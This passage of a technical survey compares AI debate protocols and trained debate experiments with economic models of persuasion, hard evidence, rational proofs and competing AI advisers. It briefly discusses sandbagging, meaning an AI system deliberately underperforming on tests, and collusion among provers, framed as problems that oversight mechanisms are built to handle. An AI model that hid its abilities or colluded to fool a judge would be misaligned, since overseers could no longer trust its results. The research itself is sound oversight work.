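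Suppose ε is 1 percent. If more than 1 percent of the answers on the list are wrong, 460 random checks will find a wrong one at least 99 percent of the time. If fewer are wrong, the result is still correct. A list of a billion answers needs no more checks than a list of a million. This version is secure only against a party with limited computing power. Another version is secure against any party, but the judge has to do more work and exchange many more messages with that party.

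The other alternative is to assume that the oracle's answers are given by a low-degree polynomial. A standard encoding can put a database's answers in this form. The judge then needs to consult the oracle only once, at a random point. This result relies on the same property of polynomials as the refereed games for EXP. There is no evident reason to expect human judgment to have this form. The paper presents the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

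A robust computation, meaning one that tolerates a fraction ε of wrong answers, has a sensitivity of at most about 1/ε, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, but the reverse bound can be looser. With the 600 studies, errors in one sixth of the answers can overturn the claim, so a judge who checked one of the 600 at random would have a one-in-six chance of finding an error. The opponent has a one-in-four chance because he checks only the 400 studies that the party says agree.

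The two approaches also handle fragile arguments differently. In the debate, the opponent calculates the sensitivity in every round and wins if it is too high. The single-party proof assumes the argument is robust, so a false claim could pass if that assumption is wrong. The party must also carry out in full the instructions that the parties fixed at the start, whereas in the debate it can break up its claims as it goes.

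### A test with trained language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models in prover-estimator debate. Each debate was about whether a given answer was correct for a question from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover and estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. More capable commercial models stood in for the human judge and decided by majority vote over several checks of the final sub-claim.

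Guan and Hou trained the estimator after each batch of debates to reduce its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the truth. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers. To follow the Stackelberg structure, they updated the prover once for every five estimator updates, so it received about 20 updates in a full run of 100 training rounds.

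Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far its behavior had moved from the original model's stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou also tried models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the estimates still fluctuated and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The largest model took four days to train for 120 rounds.

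In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent at every level, although it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory are structurally mismatched with the way language models learn, and that the failure is not just a result of small scale. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the prover barely changed during training and the experiment therefore could not show how a prover that responded to the incentives would behave. Sub-claims that do not support the main claim also violate the theorem's conditions, whatever the payoffs are. Guan and Hou list the small models, shallow debates and noisy judgments among their limitations. They report no accuracy figures for the final answers and did not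 include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the protocol's main purpose remains untested.

They suggest first making the judge's verdicts reliable, then checking the quality of the sub-claims, and training the estimator separately before the two models compete. This seems sensible, because an estimator that cannot judge a claim about a passage it has read is unlikely to recognize an obfuscated argument.

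### Wrong evidence in economic models

Economists' conditions on hard evidence concern what a party can prove, and none of those described above measures how much a verdict would change if some of the evidence were wrong. Normality and refutability both rule out false evidence by assuming that a message is available only to types for whom it is true. Lipman and Seppi use "robust" to describe inference that withstands the judge's ignorance about the parties, not false evidence. Economists may have a closer equivalent to such a measure outside the literature on hard evidence.

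In the example with five reports, nobody can forge a report, so a judge who sees three in favor of channel A knows that A is right, and two more would add nothing. Now suppose party A only describes the reports, and the judge can check one of them. If he says that three favor him, one false statement could overturn the verdict, and the sensitivity is 3. If he says that all five do, at least three statements must be false for the verdict to be wrong, and the sensitivity falls to 5/3. The judge's chance of catching a lie with one random check rises from 1/3 to 3/5.

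Sher's model of follow-up questions comes closest, because a party can say false things before he shows any evidence. In the example with three crates, one wrong description can change whether the number of damaged crates is even, so the sensitivity is 3, and the dual program gives the same one-in-three chance of catching a lie. Sher does not make this comparison. His foresight condition identifies cases where random questions don't help, but it does not measure how much they help elsewhere. His judge can also question the seller only once, so she has to weigh the remaining risk of a lie against how often sellers have good shipments, whereas the parties in a debate can repeat the procedure until almost no risk remains.

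## The computing burden of judging and of choosing the best rule

Applying a persuasion rule and finding the best one are separate computations, and one can be easy when the other is hard. For example, a judge who has the table of winning replies to the five reports can apply it by looking up the reply, but showing that no other table does better took a mathematical proof. The party has a third problem, finding a persuasive selection of facts, which is NP-hard in general. Economists have mostly worked on finding the best rule, while complexity theorists and researchers on AI debate have mostly worked on applying a rule with little computation.

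### Choosing which evidence to accept

The usual model for a single party comes from Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*. The party has type t with probability p(t) and can send one message from M(t). He always wants the judge to accept his request, but she wants to accept only some types. A persuasion rule f gives each message m a probability f(m) of acceptance. The party sends the message with the best chance, so his probability of success is

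a(t) = max of f(m) over all m in M(t).

The judge's error probability for type t is 1 − a(t) if she should accept that type and a(t) if she should reject it. The best rule minimizes the average of these errors, weighted by p(t).

Suppose a firm needs a translator who speaks both French and German but has time to test each applicant in only one language, which the applicant chooses. Of every 10 applicants, 4 speak both languages, 3 speak only French and 3 speak only German.

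| Rule | Wrong decisions per 10 applicants |
|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 4 |
| Accept anyone who passes a test in either language | 6 |
| Accept only applicants who pass in French | 3 |
| Accept only applicants who pass in German | 3 |

The firm's best rule is to choose one language arbitrarily and hire everyone who passes in it. Some mistakes are unavoidable, because an applicant with one language can show anything a bilingual applicant can. Every rule in the table therefore gives the wrong result for at least one of the three groups, the smallest of which has 3 people.

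Randomizing the verdict does not help either. Suppose the firm accepts a pass in French with probability a and a pass in German with a probability b that is no greater than a. It then makes 4(1 − a) + 3a + 3b, or 4 − a + 3b, mistakes on average, which is lowest when a is 1 and b is 0. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that some best rule never randomizes. If a rule accepts some messages with a probability between 0 and 1, the judge can look at the types who rely on the messages with the lowest such probability. If she should accept most of these types, she loses nothing by raising that probability to the next higher one in use. Otherwise, she loses nothing by lowering it to 0. Repeating this step removes all the randomization. Random questions can still be valuable in Sher's model because the judge there randomizes over which evidence to see, whereas here she randomizes only over her verdict.

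The argument about the translators also gives a general method for finding the best rule. Suppose a group of types the judge should reject can between them send every message available to a type she should accept. She must then make at least one mistake, either by rejecting the type she should accept or by accepting someone in the group. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the best rule corresponds to the least likely set of mistakes that includes at least one from every such case.

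This method confirms that a judge who hears one party and sees two of the five reports makes at least four mistakes. Exactly three reports favor the party in ten cases. In each of these, the party can show three different pairs of favorable reports, and could also show each pair if only those two reports were favorable. Each of the ten cases therefore forms a group with three cases of two favorable reports, and the judge must make a mistake in at least one case in every group. A case of three favorable reports belongs to one group and a case of two belongs to three, so three mistakes can cover at most nine of the ten groups.

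### Whether the judge would follow her own rule

In this model the judge announces her rule in advance, though she might prefer to break it after hearing the party. Suppose an applicant has taken two tests and may show the judge only one score, given as the percentage of people who did worse. The judge wants to accept applicants whose two scores add up to at least 100, and every combination of scores is equally likely. If she accepts any score above 50, she is wrong a quarter of the time. Her best rule is to accept only scores of at least 66⅔, and she is then wrong one time in six.

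The judge would still want to follow this rule after seeing a score. If applicants show the better of their two scores, the hidden score of someone who shows 60 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60. The total reaches 100 only if the hidden score is at least 40, which happens one time in three, so she prefers to reject. For an applicant who shows 80, the chance is three in four, so she prefers to accept. Accepting and rejecting are equally good at 66⅔.

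A judge's willingness to follow the best rule sometimes depends on how the parties choose between equally good messages. Suppose a television producer wants a guest with strong views of any kind. Of every 10 candidates, 2 are hawks, 2 are doves, 3 are pretenders who can talk like either, and 3 know nothing and can only stay silent. The producer's best rule is to invite anyone who expresses a strong view, which mistakenly admits the 3 pretenders. If all the pretenders talk like doves, a candidate who sounds like a dove is a pretender with probability 3/5, so the producer would rather turn him away. If half of them talk like hawks and half like doves, a candidate who sounds like a dove is a real dove with probability 4/7, and the producer keeps to the rule.

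Glazer and Rubinstein prove that a suitable division exists for every best rule when the number of types is finite. The judge therefore gains nothing from committing to the best rule in advance, since some equilibrium without commitment gives her the same result. In their proof, they compare messages to bridges across a river. If too many unwelcome travelers use one open bridge, some of them can switch to another. If no switching solves the problem, the authorities' plan was not the best one, because they could have improved it by closing some bridges.

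The result can fail when the judge has three possible decisions. Suppose an insurer can pay a claim in full, pay part of it or refuse it. Of every 10 claimants, 4 have a large loss and should be paid in full, and 6 have a small loss and should be paid in part. Only those with a small loss can prove its size. The insurer gets 1 for the right payment, −1 for the wrong one and 0 for refusing. Her best rule is to pay part to anyone who proves a small loss and refuse everyone else. But she would then know that claimants without proof have large losses, and she would prefer to pay them in full. If claimants expected that, those with small losses would hide their proof.

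Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, shows that neither commitment nor randomization has any value for the judge, however many decisions she can choose from, if her payoff is a *concave* function of the party's payoff. This means that as the party's payoff rises in equal steps, hers never rises by more, or falls by less, than in the step before. With only two decisions, the condition always holds, because two points lie on a straight line. It also holds for an employer who wants to pay each worker her exact productivity and whose loss is the square of the difference. The insurer violates it, because when a loss is large, moving from refusal to part payment lowers her payoff by 1, while moving on to full payment raises it by 2.

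### How long it takes to find the best rule

These theorems describe the best rule but don't give a fast way to compute it. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) studies how the computing time grows with the number of types, n, and the number of messages in three versions of the game.

In the first version, nobody commits to anything, and an algorithm can always find an equilibrium in polynomial time. It treats the types as sources of a flow that runs through the messages they can send. It repeatedly calculates the largest possible flow, settles part of the equilibrium and removes that part from the network. But the equilibrium it finds may not be good for the judge, who can be right up to twice as often with the best rule as in the worst equilibrium.

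In the second version, the judge commits to a rule, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's model. If she ignores the evidence and always gives the likelier verdict, she is right at least half the time, so the best rule is right at most twice as often. Hoefer and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a rule within a factor of 2 − ε of the best, for any fixed ε above 0. In the worst cases, a computer cannot efficiently find a rule much better than ignoring the evidence, even when one exists. Because the best rule is also an equilibrium, finding the judge's best equilibrium is hard, although finding some equilibrium is easy.

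In the third version, the party commits in advance to what he will show in each situation. Suppose 30 of a seller's 100 machines are sound, and he can prove that any of the other 70 is faulty. If he promised to reveal the faults in 41 of them, the buyer would know that 30 of the remaining 59 machines are sound and would accept all 59. Without the promise, he would reveal no faults and she would reject all 100.

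Finding the party's best promise is much harder to approximate. Again unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor of n^(1 − ε) in general, so one that is off by a factor proportional to n is about as good as any. The hard part is choosing which messages the judge should find persuasive.

Some kinds of evidence make these problems easier. The table shows the guarantees of the best algorithms that Hoefer and colleagues list. "Exact" means that a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best solution.

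| Evidence | Judge commits | Party commits |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor proportional to n |
| Each type can send at most two messages | Within a factor of 1.1 | Within a factor proportional to n |
| Evidence allows foresight | Exact | Within a factor proportional to n |
| Every type can send some common message, such as silence | Within a factor of 2 | Exact |
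| Each type can prove every true statement about itself | Exact | Exact |

Sher's foresight condition on the evidence helps the judge but does not help the party choose his promises, while the option of silence helps the party but not the judge. The last row covers complete provability, which Grossman and Milgrom assumed, so the classic disclosure models are among the easiest to compute.

### A hardness proof that uses two provers

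A related economic model, *Bayesian persuasion*, has no hard evidence, so the party can send any message in any situation. The party commits to a way of choosing messages, and the judge trusts the commitment. In *public* persuasion, many people hear the same message. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) gives an example with three voters and a candidate whose position on some issue is equally likely to be A, B or C. Each voter likes a different position. Voting for the candidate gives a voter 1 if the candidate holds the position that voter likes and −1 if not. Voting for the rival gives −1/4 either way.

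With no information, each voter expects to lose 1/3 if the candidate wins, and so votes for the rival. The candidate's supporter, who knows the candidate's position, can promise to announce at random one of the two positions that the candidate does not hold. If the announcement is "not A", the voters who like B and C each see an even chance that the candidate holds their position. They expect to break even, so both vote for the candidate. The other two announcements work the same way, so the candidate always wins a majority.

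With many voters and possible positions, finding the best messages is hard, and Castiglioni and colleagues prove this using a game between a judge and two provers. Their proof has four steps:

1. It starts with 3SAT, the NP-complete problem of whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a formula, where each clause involves three variables. A known theorem converts any such formula into a slightly longer one for which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of them.
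2. The judge divides the variables and the clauses into about √n groups each, where n is the length of the formula. She sends a random group of variables to one prover and a random group of clauses to the other. Each replies with truth values. She accepts if the second prover's values satisfy his clauses and the two provers agree on the variables they share. If the formula can be satisfied, they can always pass. Otherwise they fail with at least some fixed probability.
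3. The provers' strategies become the unknowns in a list of inequalities. If the provers can always pass, some choice of the unknowns satisfies a certain number k of the inequalities. If not, no choice does, even when each inequality may be violated slightly.
4. Each inequality becomes a voter, and the unknowns become the probabilities that voters assign to the possible situations. A voter supports the candidate when her inequality holds, so the candidate gets k votes only if some message can produce beliefs that satisfy k inequalities.

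If the formula can be satisfied, some set of messages makes the candidate win every time, and otherwise no message can ever make the candidate win. So even a rough approximation of the best messages would answer the original 3SAT question.

The provers' answers are about √n bits long, so the game's size N is roughly 2^√n. An algorithm that takes N^(log N) steps therefore takes about 2ⁿ steps. Many theorists believe the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a conjecture that 3SAT cannot be solved much faster than that. If the hypothesis is true, the voting problem requires quasipolynomial time, and Castiglioni and colleagues give an algorithm that takes about that long.

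The two provers here are partners with the same goal, unlike the opposed parties in a refereed game. The proof uses the game only to measure how hard the voting problem is. The voters correspond to inequalities, not to the judge, so the proof does not show that persuading voters is equivalent to arguing before a judge.

### When inventing a good lie is hard

So far the party has had a fixed set of messages and no trouble choosing among them. Glazer and Rubinstein (2012), in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, dropped both assumptions. Their party can tell any lie but has trouble thinking of one that works. In their opening example, the hostess of a full bar in Tel Aviv told a visitor that only people meeting a friend inside could enter, so the visitor claimed to have a friend there. The visitor would not have known which lie to tell if the hostess had not explained the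 rule.

In the model, the party answers several yes-or-no questions about himself, and the judge cannot check the answers. She announces a list of rules, called a *codex*, each of the form "if you answer this way to these questions, you must answer that way to another". The party first checks whether his true answers satisfy the codex. If they don't, he picks a rule they violate and makes the change it requires. If the changed answers still violate the codex, he goes back to his true answers and tries another rule.

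Suppose the judge wants people who have the same attitude, positive or negative, to three scenarios. If her rule is that the second and third answers must match the first, everyone can pass by copying the first answer. She does better to arrange the scenarios in a circle and require that whenever two neighboring answers differ, the next one must match the second of them. Consistent people pass by telling the truth. Someone whose true answers are yes, no, no fails because his third and first answers differ and his second doesn't match the first. If he changes the second answer to yes, he has yes, yes, no, which also fails. If he keeps changing whichever answer breaks the rule, he goes through all six mixed sets of answers, none of which pass, and returns to his true answers. Glazer and Rubinstein call this a "circle of lies".

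They prove that the judge can accept exactly the people she wants, with all of them answering truthfully, if and only if every unacceptable set of answers leads to such a circle. That is, changing one answer at a time can lead to a circle of unacceptable sets without passing through an acceptable one. This condition is easy to meet when she wants to accept few people. When it is not met, she has to let some deserving people exaggerate, as the lender did in Green and Laffont's model.

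Experiments partly supported the model. Glazer and Rubinstein asked people who had taken a game theory course three personal questions, such as whether they preferred cheesecake or chocolate cake. They then showed them six rules and asked how they would answer if they wanted to enter a lottery. Of those whose true answers satisfied the rules, 80 percent gave answers that passed, compared with 54 percent of those whom the rules guided to a lie that would pass and 36 percent of the rest. Those who passed took a median of 125, 157 and 317 seconds respectively. A codex designed to stop everyone who did not deserve to pass still let 34 percent of them through. The model predicts that none would pass, but random answers would have passed 25 percent of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers were acceptable.

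The difficulty of lying helps the judge here, whereas in an obfuscated argument difficulty protects the liar. Glazer and Rubinstein mention that Morton Kamien and Eitan Zemel had already interpreted the NP-completeness of 3SAT-like problems as a result about lying. The judge may also have a lot of work, because the codexes used in the proofs contain at least one rule for every set of answers she wants to reject, possibly about a million rules for 20 questions. The model ignores the time she would need to read them.

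### How much of a debate the judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work in an AI debate by the number of bits the judge reads. The parties debate a yes-or-no question about an n-bit input. They know the input, have unlimited computing power and take turns writing a transcript. The judge reads single bits of the input or the transcript, and may choose each one after seeing the previous one. The question's *debate query complexity* is the smallest number of bits the judge must read for the honest party always to win, regardless of the transcript's length.

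Suppose the judge must say whether the number of damaged crates in a shipment of a million is odd. One party goes through the crates and writes down, after each one, whether the count so far is odd or even. The opponent names a crate where the record goes wrong. The judge reads 23 bits: 20 for the crate's number and one each for the record before it, the crate's condition and the record after it.

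The same method, which doubly-efficient debate also uses, works for any calculation that a circuit of s simple logic gates can perform, and the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. If the circuit is shallow, the parties can instead trace a path from its output to a single input bit. The judge then reads one bit per level plus that input bit.

No method can do much better. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible inputs. If the answer can depend on any of n input bits, she must be able to reach all n, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n, or about 20 for a million bits. A judge who makes random choices and is allowed to be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

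The main theorem states that the questions a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in *PSPACE/poly*, which is PSPACE with an added advice string that depends only on the length of the input. To show that a judge can settle all these questions this way, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an ordinary public debate and its polynomial-time judge. They then have the parties debate that judge's reasoning too, so the actual judge checks only one step of it. In the other direction, a judge who reads so few bits can only ever look at polynomially many places. The parties can therefore leave out every round she would never look at, and her reading plan fits in a table that serves as the advice.

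The exact number of bits may be hard to determine, because a proof that some question in NP requires log₂ n + 6 bits would also show that the question needs circuits with at least 8n gates. The best lower bound proved so far for a specific problem of this kind is about 5n.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues present the result as strong theoretical support for debate, since human effort would grow only with log n. But the number of bits is probably a poor measure of that effort. Checking whether one crate changes an odd count to an even one takes a moment, while judging a single step in a medical argument may require reading a great deal of background. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list questions to human judges among their open problems, along with parties of limited computing power and tests with real language models. Obfuscated arguments cannot arise in this model because parties with unlimited power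 can find any flaw. The honest party may also need exponential time to work out his moves, even though the judge reads only a few bits.

### Learning to play a debate

A rule with good guarantees is useful only if the parties learn to play well under it. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats debate as a game that two parties repeat T times, each choosing one of N possible messages every time. If a message is 100 bits long, N is about 10³⁰, so a party cannot list all its options.

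The measure of learning is *regret*, how much more a party would have earned by always playing the best single message in hindsight. If one party's gain is the other's loss and both keep their average regret small, their average play approaches optimal play. Methods that track every message achieve this, but their running time grows with N.

Chen and colleagues instead give each party an oracle, which stands for an AI system that finds the best reply to the opponent's past strategies. Earlier work proved that an oracle isn't enough in general, because any efficient algorithm can still have regret of about √N, or 10¹⁵ in the example. The regret falls to about √(T ln N) if the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing. After 10,000 debates with payoffs between 0 and 1, that is about 830, or 0.08 per debate, leaving out a constant factor. The noise helps because it makes a party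 less predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent can easily beat someone who always plays the best reply to past moves.

Chen and colleagues also designed an algorithm that protects against a second kind of regret, the loss from not having replaced one particular message with another every time it came up. Its running time depends on T but not N, whereas an earlier method took time proportional to N². In small experiments with AI debate, adding noise improved the outcome in some settings.

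The analysis counts each call to the oracle as a single step, but finding the best reply in a real debate may be the hardest part, particularly if it means spotting the flaw in a long argument. The algorithms learn from good replies but rely on the oracle to find them.

### What the two fields hold fixed

Economists who look for the best rule take the probabilities and the evidence as given and count only the judge's mistakes. If a party may show any 50 of 100 reports, a persuasion rule has to classify about 10²⁹ possible selections, yet in Glazer and Rubinstein's model such a rule is no harder for the judge to apply than one with ten entries. Theorists who study refereed games instead fix the judge's running time and ask which questions she could settle under any rules of debate.

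The two fields also measure "polynomial time" against different quantities. Hoefer and colleagues use the number of types, all of which are listed in the description of the game. Theorists who study refereed games use the length of one input. If each type is described by 100 yes-or-no facts, there are about 10³⁰ possible types. Even Hoefer and colleagues' fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium could not run on a list that long, while a judge in a refereed game would only have to read the 100 facts.

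Glazer and Rubinstein therefore do not ask which rule makes the fewest mistakes among those a judge with little time could apply, and the theorems about refereed games do not establish how often she would be wrong on questions that no fast rule can always answer correctly.

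## What the parties want and who sets the rules

Theorems about refereed games also assume the parties' motives are fixed. One party wants only a yes and the other wants only a no, so the truth always helps one of them. Both follow a protocol that someone else chose. In other models, a party may want money, share some of the judge's goals, or care about something the verdict doesn't affect, and the parties sometimes set part of the rules.

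### Paying for the right answer

A judge who can pay a party may not need a second party to argue against him. In *Rational proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) replaced the prover of an interactive proof, who may lie, with one who says whatever earns him the most money, and looked for payments that make the truth his most profitable answer.

MIT News' *Algorithmic incentives* gives the example of a dinner with 20 possible guests and conditions such as "Alice or Bob must come". The judge wants to know how many of the 1,048,576 possible guest lists satisfy all the conditions. She can't test them all, so she sells a lottery ticket, then writes down a random list and pays the ticket holder $1,048,576 if it satisfies the conditions. If exactly 300 lists do, the ticket is worth $300 on average, and a party who bids that amount has told her the answer.

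A lone bidder might offer less than the ticket is worth. Azar and Micali therefore rely on *proper scoring rules*, which are payment schemes for experts who make forecasts. Under such a rule, an expert earns the most on average by reporting the probability he believes. Suppose there are only three possible guests, Alice, Bob and Carol, and the only condition is that Alice or Bob must come. Six of the eight possible lists satisfy it. The party claims that a fraction q of the lists do. The judge picks one list at random, checks it and pays him, in dollars,

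32 − 32(1 − q)² if the list satisfies the condition, and 32 − 32q² if it doesn't.

This is a rescaled version of the Brier score, which Guan and Hou used to train their estimator.

| The party's claim | Payment if the list satisfies the condition | Payment if it doesn't | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | $27.50 | $19.50 | $25.50 |
| 6 of 8 (true) | $30.00 | $14.00 | $26.00 |
| 7 of 8 | $31.50 | $7.50 | $25.50 |
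| 8 of 8 | $32.00 | $0.00 | $24.00 |

If the true fraction is p, claiming q lowers the party's expected payment by 32(q − p)², so he does best to count correctly and report the result. The judge believes his claim because of this payment rule, since the one list she checks tells her almost nothing about whether the claim is right.

The party could send any number whatever the truth was, so every type has the same set of messages and the claim is not hard evidence. Micali told MIT News that computer scientists think of valuable information as the output of a long computation, whereas economists think of it as a probability distribution over states of the world, and that the two views "had to converge". In this example, the judge connects them by picking a list at random. The number of valid lists is a fixed mathematical fact, but whether a random list is valid is an uncertain event, and economists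 already knew how to pay for honest forecasts of such events.

Azar and Micali prove that a single message is enough for every function in #P, the class of functions that count the witnesses for a question in NP. The message is the count itself. With a fixed number of rounds, rational proofs settle exactly the questions in the *counting hierarchy*, where counting problems can build on the answers to other counting problems. Ordinary interactive proofs with a fixed number of rounds are much weaker. With polynomially many rounds, both kinds of proof settle exactly the questions in PSPACE.

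The payments must be large enough to matter to the party. With 20 guests and the same formula, a claim that is off by one list costs him about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ dollars, so he might prefer to guess. He must also have no larger stake in the answer. For example, the contractor with the disputed bill would not admit to an error for $32.

### Paying several parties

Researchers measure how much the payments matter by the *utility gap*, the least a party loses by leading the judge to a wrong answer. They limit payments to a fixed range, because otherwise a judge with a large enough budget could make any gap look big.

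Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, study a team whose members agree on a strategy in advance, answer the judge's questions without communicating, and try to maximize their total payment. Complexity theorists had already shown that such a team can convince a judge of any correct "yes" answer to a problem in NEXP. The judge always accepts a true claim and accepts a false one at most a third of the time. Chen, McCauley and Singh add payments. The team first answers yes or no. A "no" earns 1/2 and ends the game. After a "yes", the team has to give the proof, and it earns 1 if it convinces the judge and 0 otherwise.

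If the true answer is yes, the team earns 1 for answering yes and 1/2 for answering no. If the true answer is no, it earns 1/2 for answering no and, on average, at most 1/3 for answering yes. A wrong answer therefore lowers the team's expected payment by at least 1/6, however long the question is. The guaranteed payment for "no" gives the judge a reason to believe that answer even when it has no known proof.

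The exact power of these teams depends on the utility gap. If the gap stays constant as inputs get longer, the teams can solve exactly the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with a constant number of queries to a NEXP oracle, all chosen in advance. If the gap may shrink polynomially, the algorithm may make polynomially many queries. Two parties and three rounds of messages are enough in either case.

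A team has no reason to expose its own mistakes. In *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2017), the judge pays each party separately. In the paper's example, she wants to know whether she can color the points of a graph with three colors so that no line joins two points of the same color. She asks party 1, who must send a coloring if he says yes. She then asks party 2 whether the coloring is valid. If party 2 says it isn't, he must name a line that joins two points of the same color, and the judge checks only those two points.

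| What happens | Party 1 earns | Party 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 says no | $1 | Nothing |
| Party 1 sends a coloring and party 2 accepts it | $2 | $1 |
| Party 2 correctly names a bad line | $0 | $2 |
| Party 2 names a line that is fine | $2 | $0 |

Party 2 earns $2 by exposing a bad coloring and $1 by accepting it. If the coloring is good, he earns $1 by accepting it and nothing by objecting. Party 1 can predict this, so he sends a valid coloring if one exists and otherwise says that none exists. In a refereed game, party 2 would gain nothing by agreeing with a correct answer. Chen, McCauley and Singh note that refereed games also need at least one party who can be trusted to tell the truth, whereas this game does not assume that anyone is honest.

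The scheme is vulnerable to collusion. If no valid coloring exists and party 2 accepts a bad one, the two parties earn $3 together, compared with $1 if party 1 tells the truth, so party 1 could share his gain with party 2 and leave both better off. The model rules this out by assuming that each party cares only about his own payment from the judge.

With a polynomial utility gap, separately paid parties can settle any problem that a polynomial-time algorithm could settle with an oracle for NEXP, even if each question to the oracle depends on earlier answers. A team can't generally be trusted to answer a sequence of dependent questions, because it might answer one falsely to earn more on later ones. Refereed games, in which the parties are opposed, can settle only problems in EXP, so separately paid parties can settle more problems than opposed ones, assuming that NEXP is larger than EXP.

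### Competition between biased advisers

The judge may have no control over the parties' payoffs. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who consults several AI systems whose developers each want to influence what she does. For example, a doctor might ask systems sponsored by different drug companies which drug to prescribe.

Suppose there are two companies. On a scale from 0 to 1, a cure from either drug is worth 0.6 to the doctor. It is worth 0.8 to a company if its own drug cures the patient and 0.4 if its rival's does. A failed treatment is worth 0.2 to the doctor, 0.4 to the company whose drug she chose and 0 to the other. Neither company shares the doctor's goals, but the average of their payoffs always equals hers because their biases cancel out.

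In general, let u(a, y) be the judge's payoff when she takes action a and the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the payoff of developer i. The condition, which Collina and colleagues call *approximate market alignment*, is that some weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and some constant c satisfy

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. In the example with the drugs, ε is 0.

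The developers move first. Each commits to a rule for how its system will reply in any conversation, as a company does when it releases a model with fixed weights. The judge knows these rules, questions the systems as she likes and then acts. Let V be the payoff she could expect from a single system whose goals exactly matched hers. Under one further condition, Collina and colleagues prove that she gets at least V − 2ε in every equilibrium.

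The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the judge got less than V − 2ε in some equilibrium. If any one developer switched to the rule that the perfectly aligned system would follow, she could ignore the other systems and get at least V. The weighted average of the developers' payoffs, apart from the constant c, stays within ε of hers, so it would rise. At least one developer would then gain by switching, which cannot happen in an equilibrium. The argument also requires the switch to lead to the same decisions whichever developer makes it. This holds if the aligned system could teach the judge which action is best, since she would then take that action whoever had taught her.

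Two variations relax this condition. In the first, the aligned system could teach her only roughly how good each action is, and a similar bound holds if she always reports her beliefs honestly and chooses better actions more often but not always. In the second, she tests all the systems and then uses only the best one. The bound of V − 2ε then holds with no further condition, because her decisions depend only on the system she chose.

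Collina and colleagues say their model can be viewed as an extension of AI debate beyond two-party contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Their parties want to influence what the judge does, whereas debaters want her to name them the winner. But their guarantee does not generalize debate, because it guarantees nothing in a simple two-party contest. Suppose one party earns 1 for a verdict of yes, the other earns 1 for a verdict of no, and the judge earns 1 for a correct verdict. For a given verdict, only the judge's payoff depends on whether it is correct. Every weighted average of the parties' payoffs therefore differs from hers by at least 1/2 in some case, so ε is at least 1/2 and the guarantee is at most V − 1, which is no more than zero. The guarantee helps this judge only if the parties care to some extent about whether the verdict is correct.

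That may be true of companies that want satisfied customers. Collina and colleagues also consider developers who all try to match the judge's goals but make independent random errors. With enough systems, the errors average out. For ten possible actions and ten states, their formula requires about 415 systems to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. Developers who train on similar data would probably make similar errors, which would not average out.

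Collina and colleagues had a language model score 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its scores as the judge's preferences. They then scored the same scenarios with 100 reworded versions of the prompt. The best weighted combination of these versions had about half the squared error of the best single version. On movie ratings by real people, a combination with nonnegative weights cut the error by about three quarters. A simple average did badly in both tests, and for the movies it was worse than the best single version. These results suggest that a good combination often exists, but in the ethics test the judge was a version of the same model, which makes a match easier.

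The judge has to reason like the judge in an economic model, who understands every conversation rule and draws correct conclusions from whatever she hears. Collina and colleagues note that the developers would have to find an equilibrium of a very complex game, and they describe protocols that demand less of the participants as a key direction for further work.

### Abilities that can be hidden but not faked

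Developers and governments also set rules for a single AI system whose goals and abilities they don't know. A system may do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, but it cannot pass a test beyond its abilities. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds this asymmetry into a model. The UK AISI grant to Bergemann and Morris supported this work.

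In the model, a system's type includes its preferences, the actions it can carry out and the information it can obtain. Bergemann and colleagues write t ⊵ t′ if type t can pass every test that type t′ can. The types that t can claim to be are then

C(t) = {t′ : t ⊵ t′}.

Suppose there are three types of increasing ability, and each can do everything the weaker ones can. The weakest can't pass for either of the others, the middle one can pass for the weakest, and the strongest can pass for both. Passing a difficult test is hard evidence of ability, but failing it doesn't prove a lack of ability, because a stronger type can fail on purpose. The same is true of Lipman's man with $20.

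The order is *transitive*, meaning that if t can pass for t′ and t′ can pass for t″, then t can pass for t″. Bergemann and colleagues explain that certificates work this way when their holders can withhold them but not forge them. Transitivity is also Green and Laffont's nested range condition, which the loan applicants violated. A revelation principle therefore follows.

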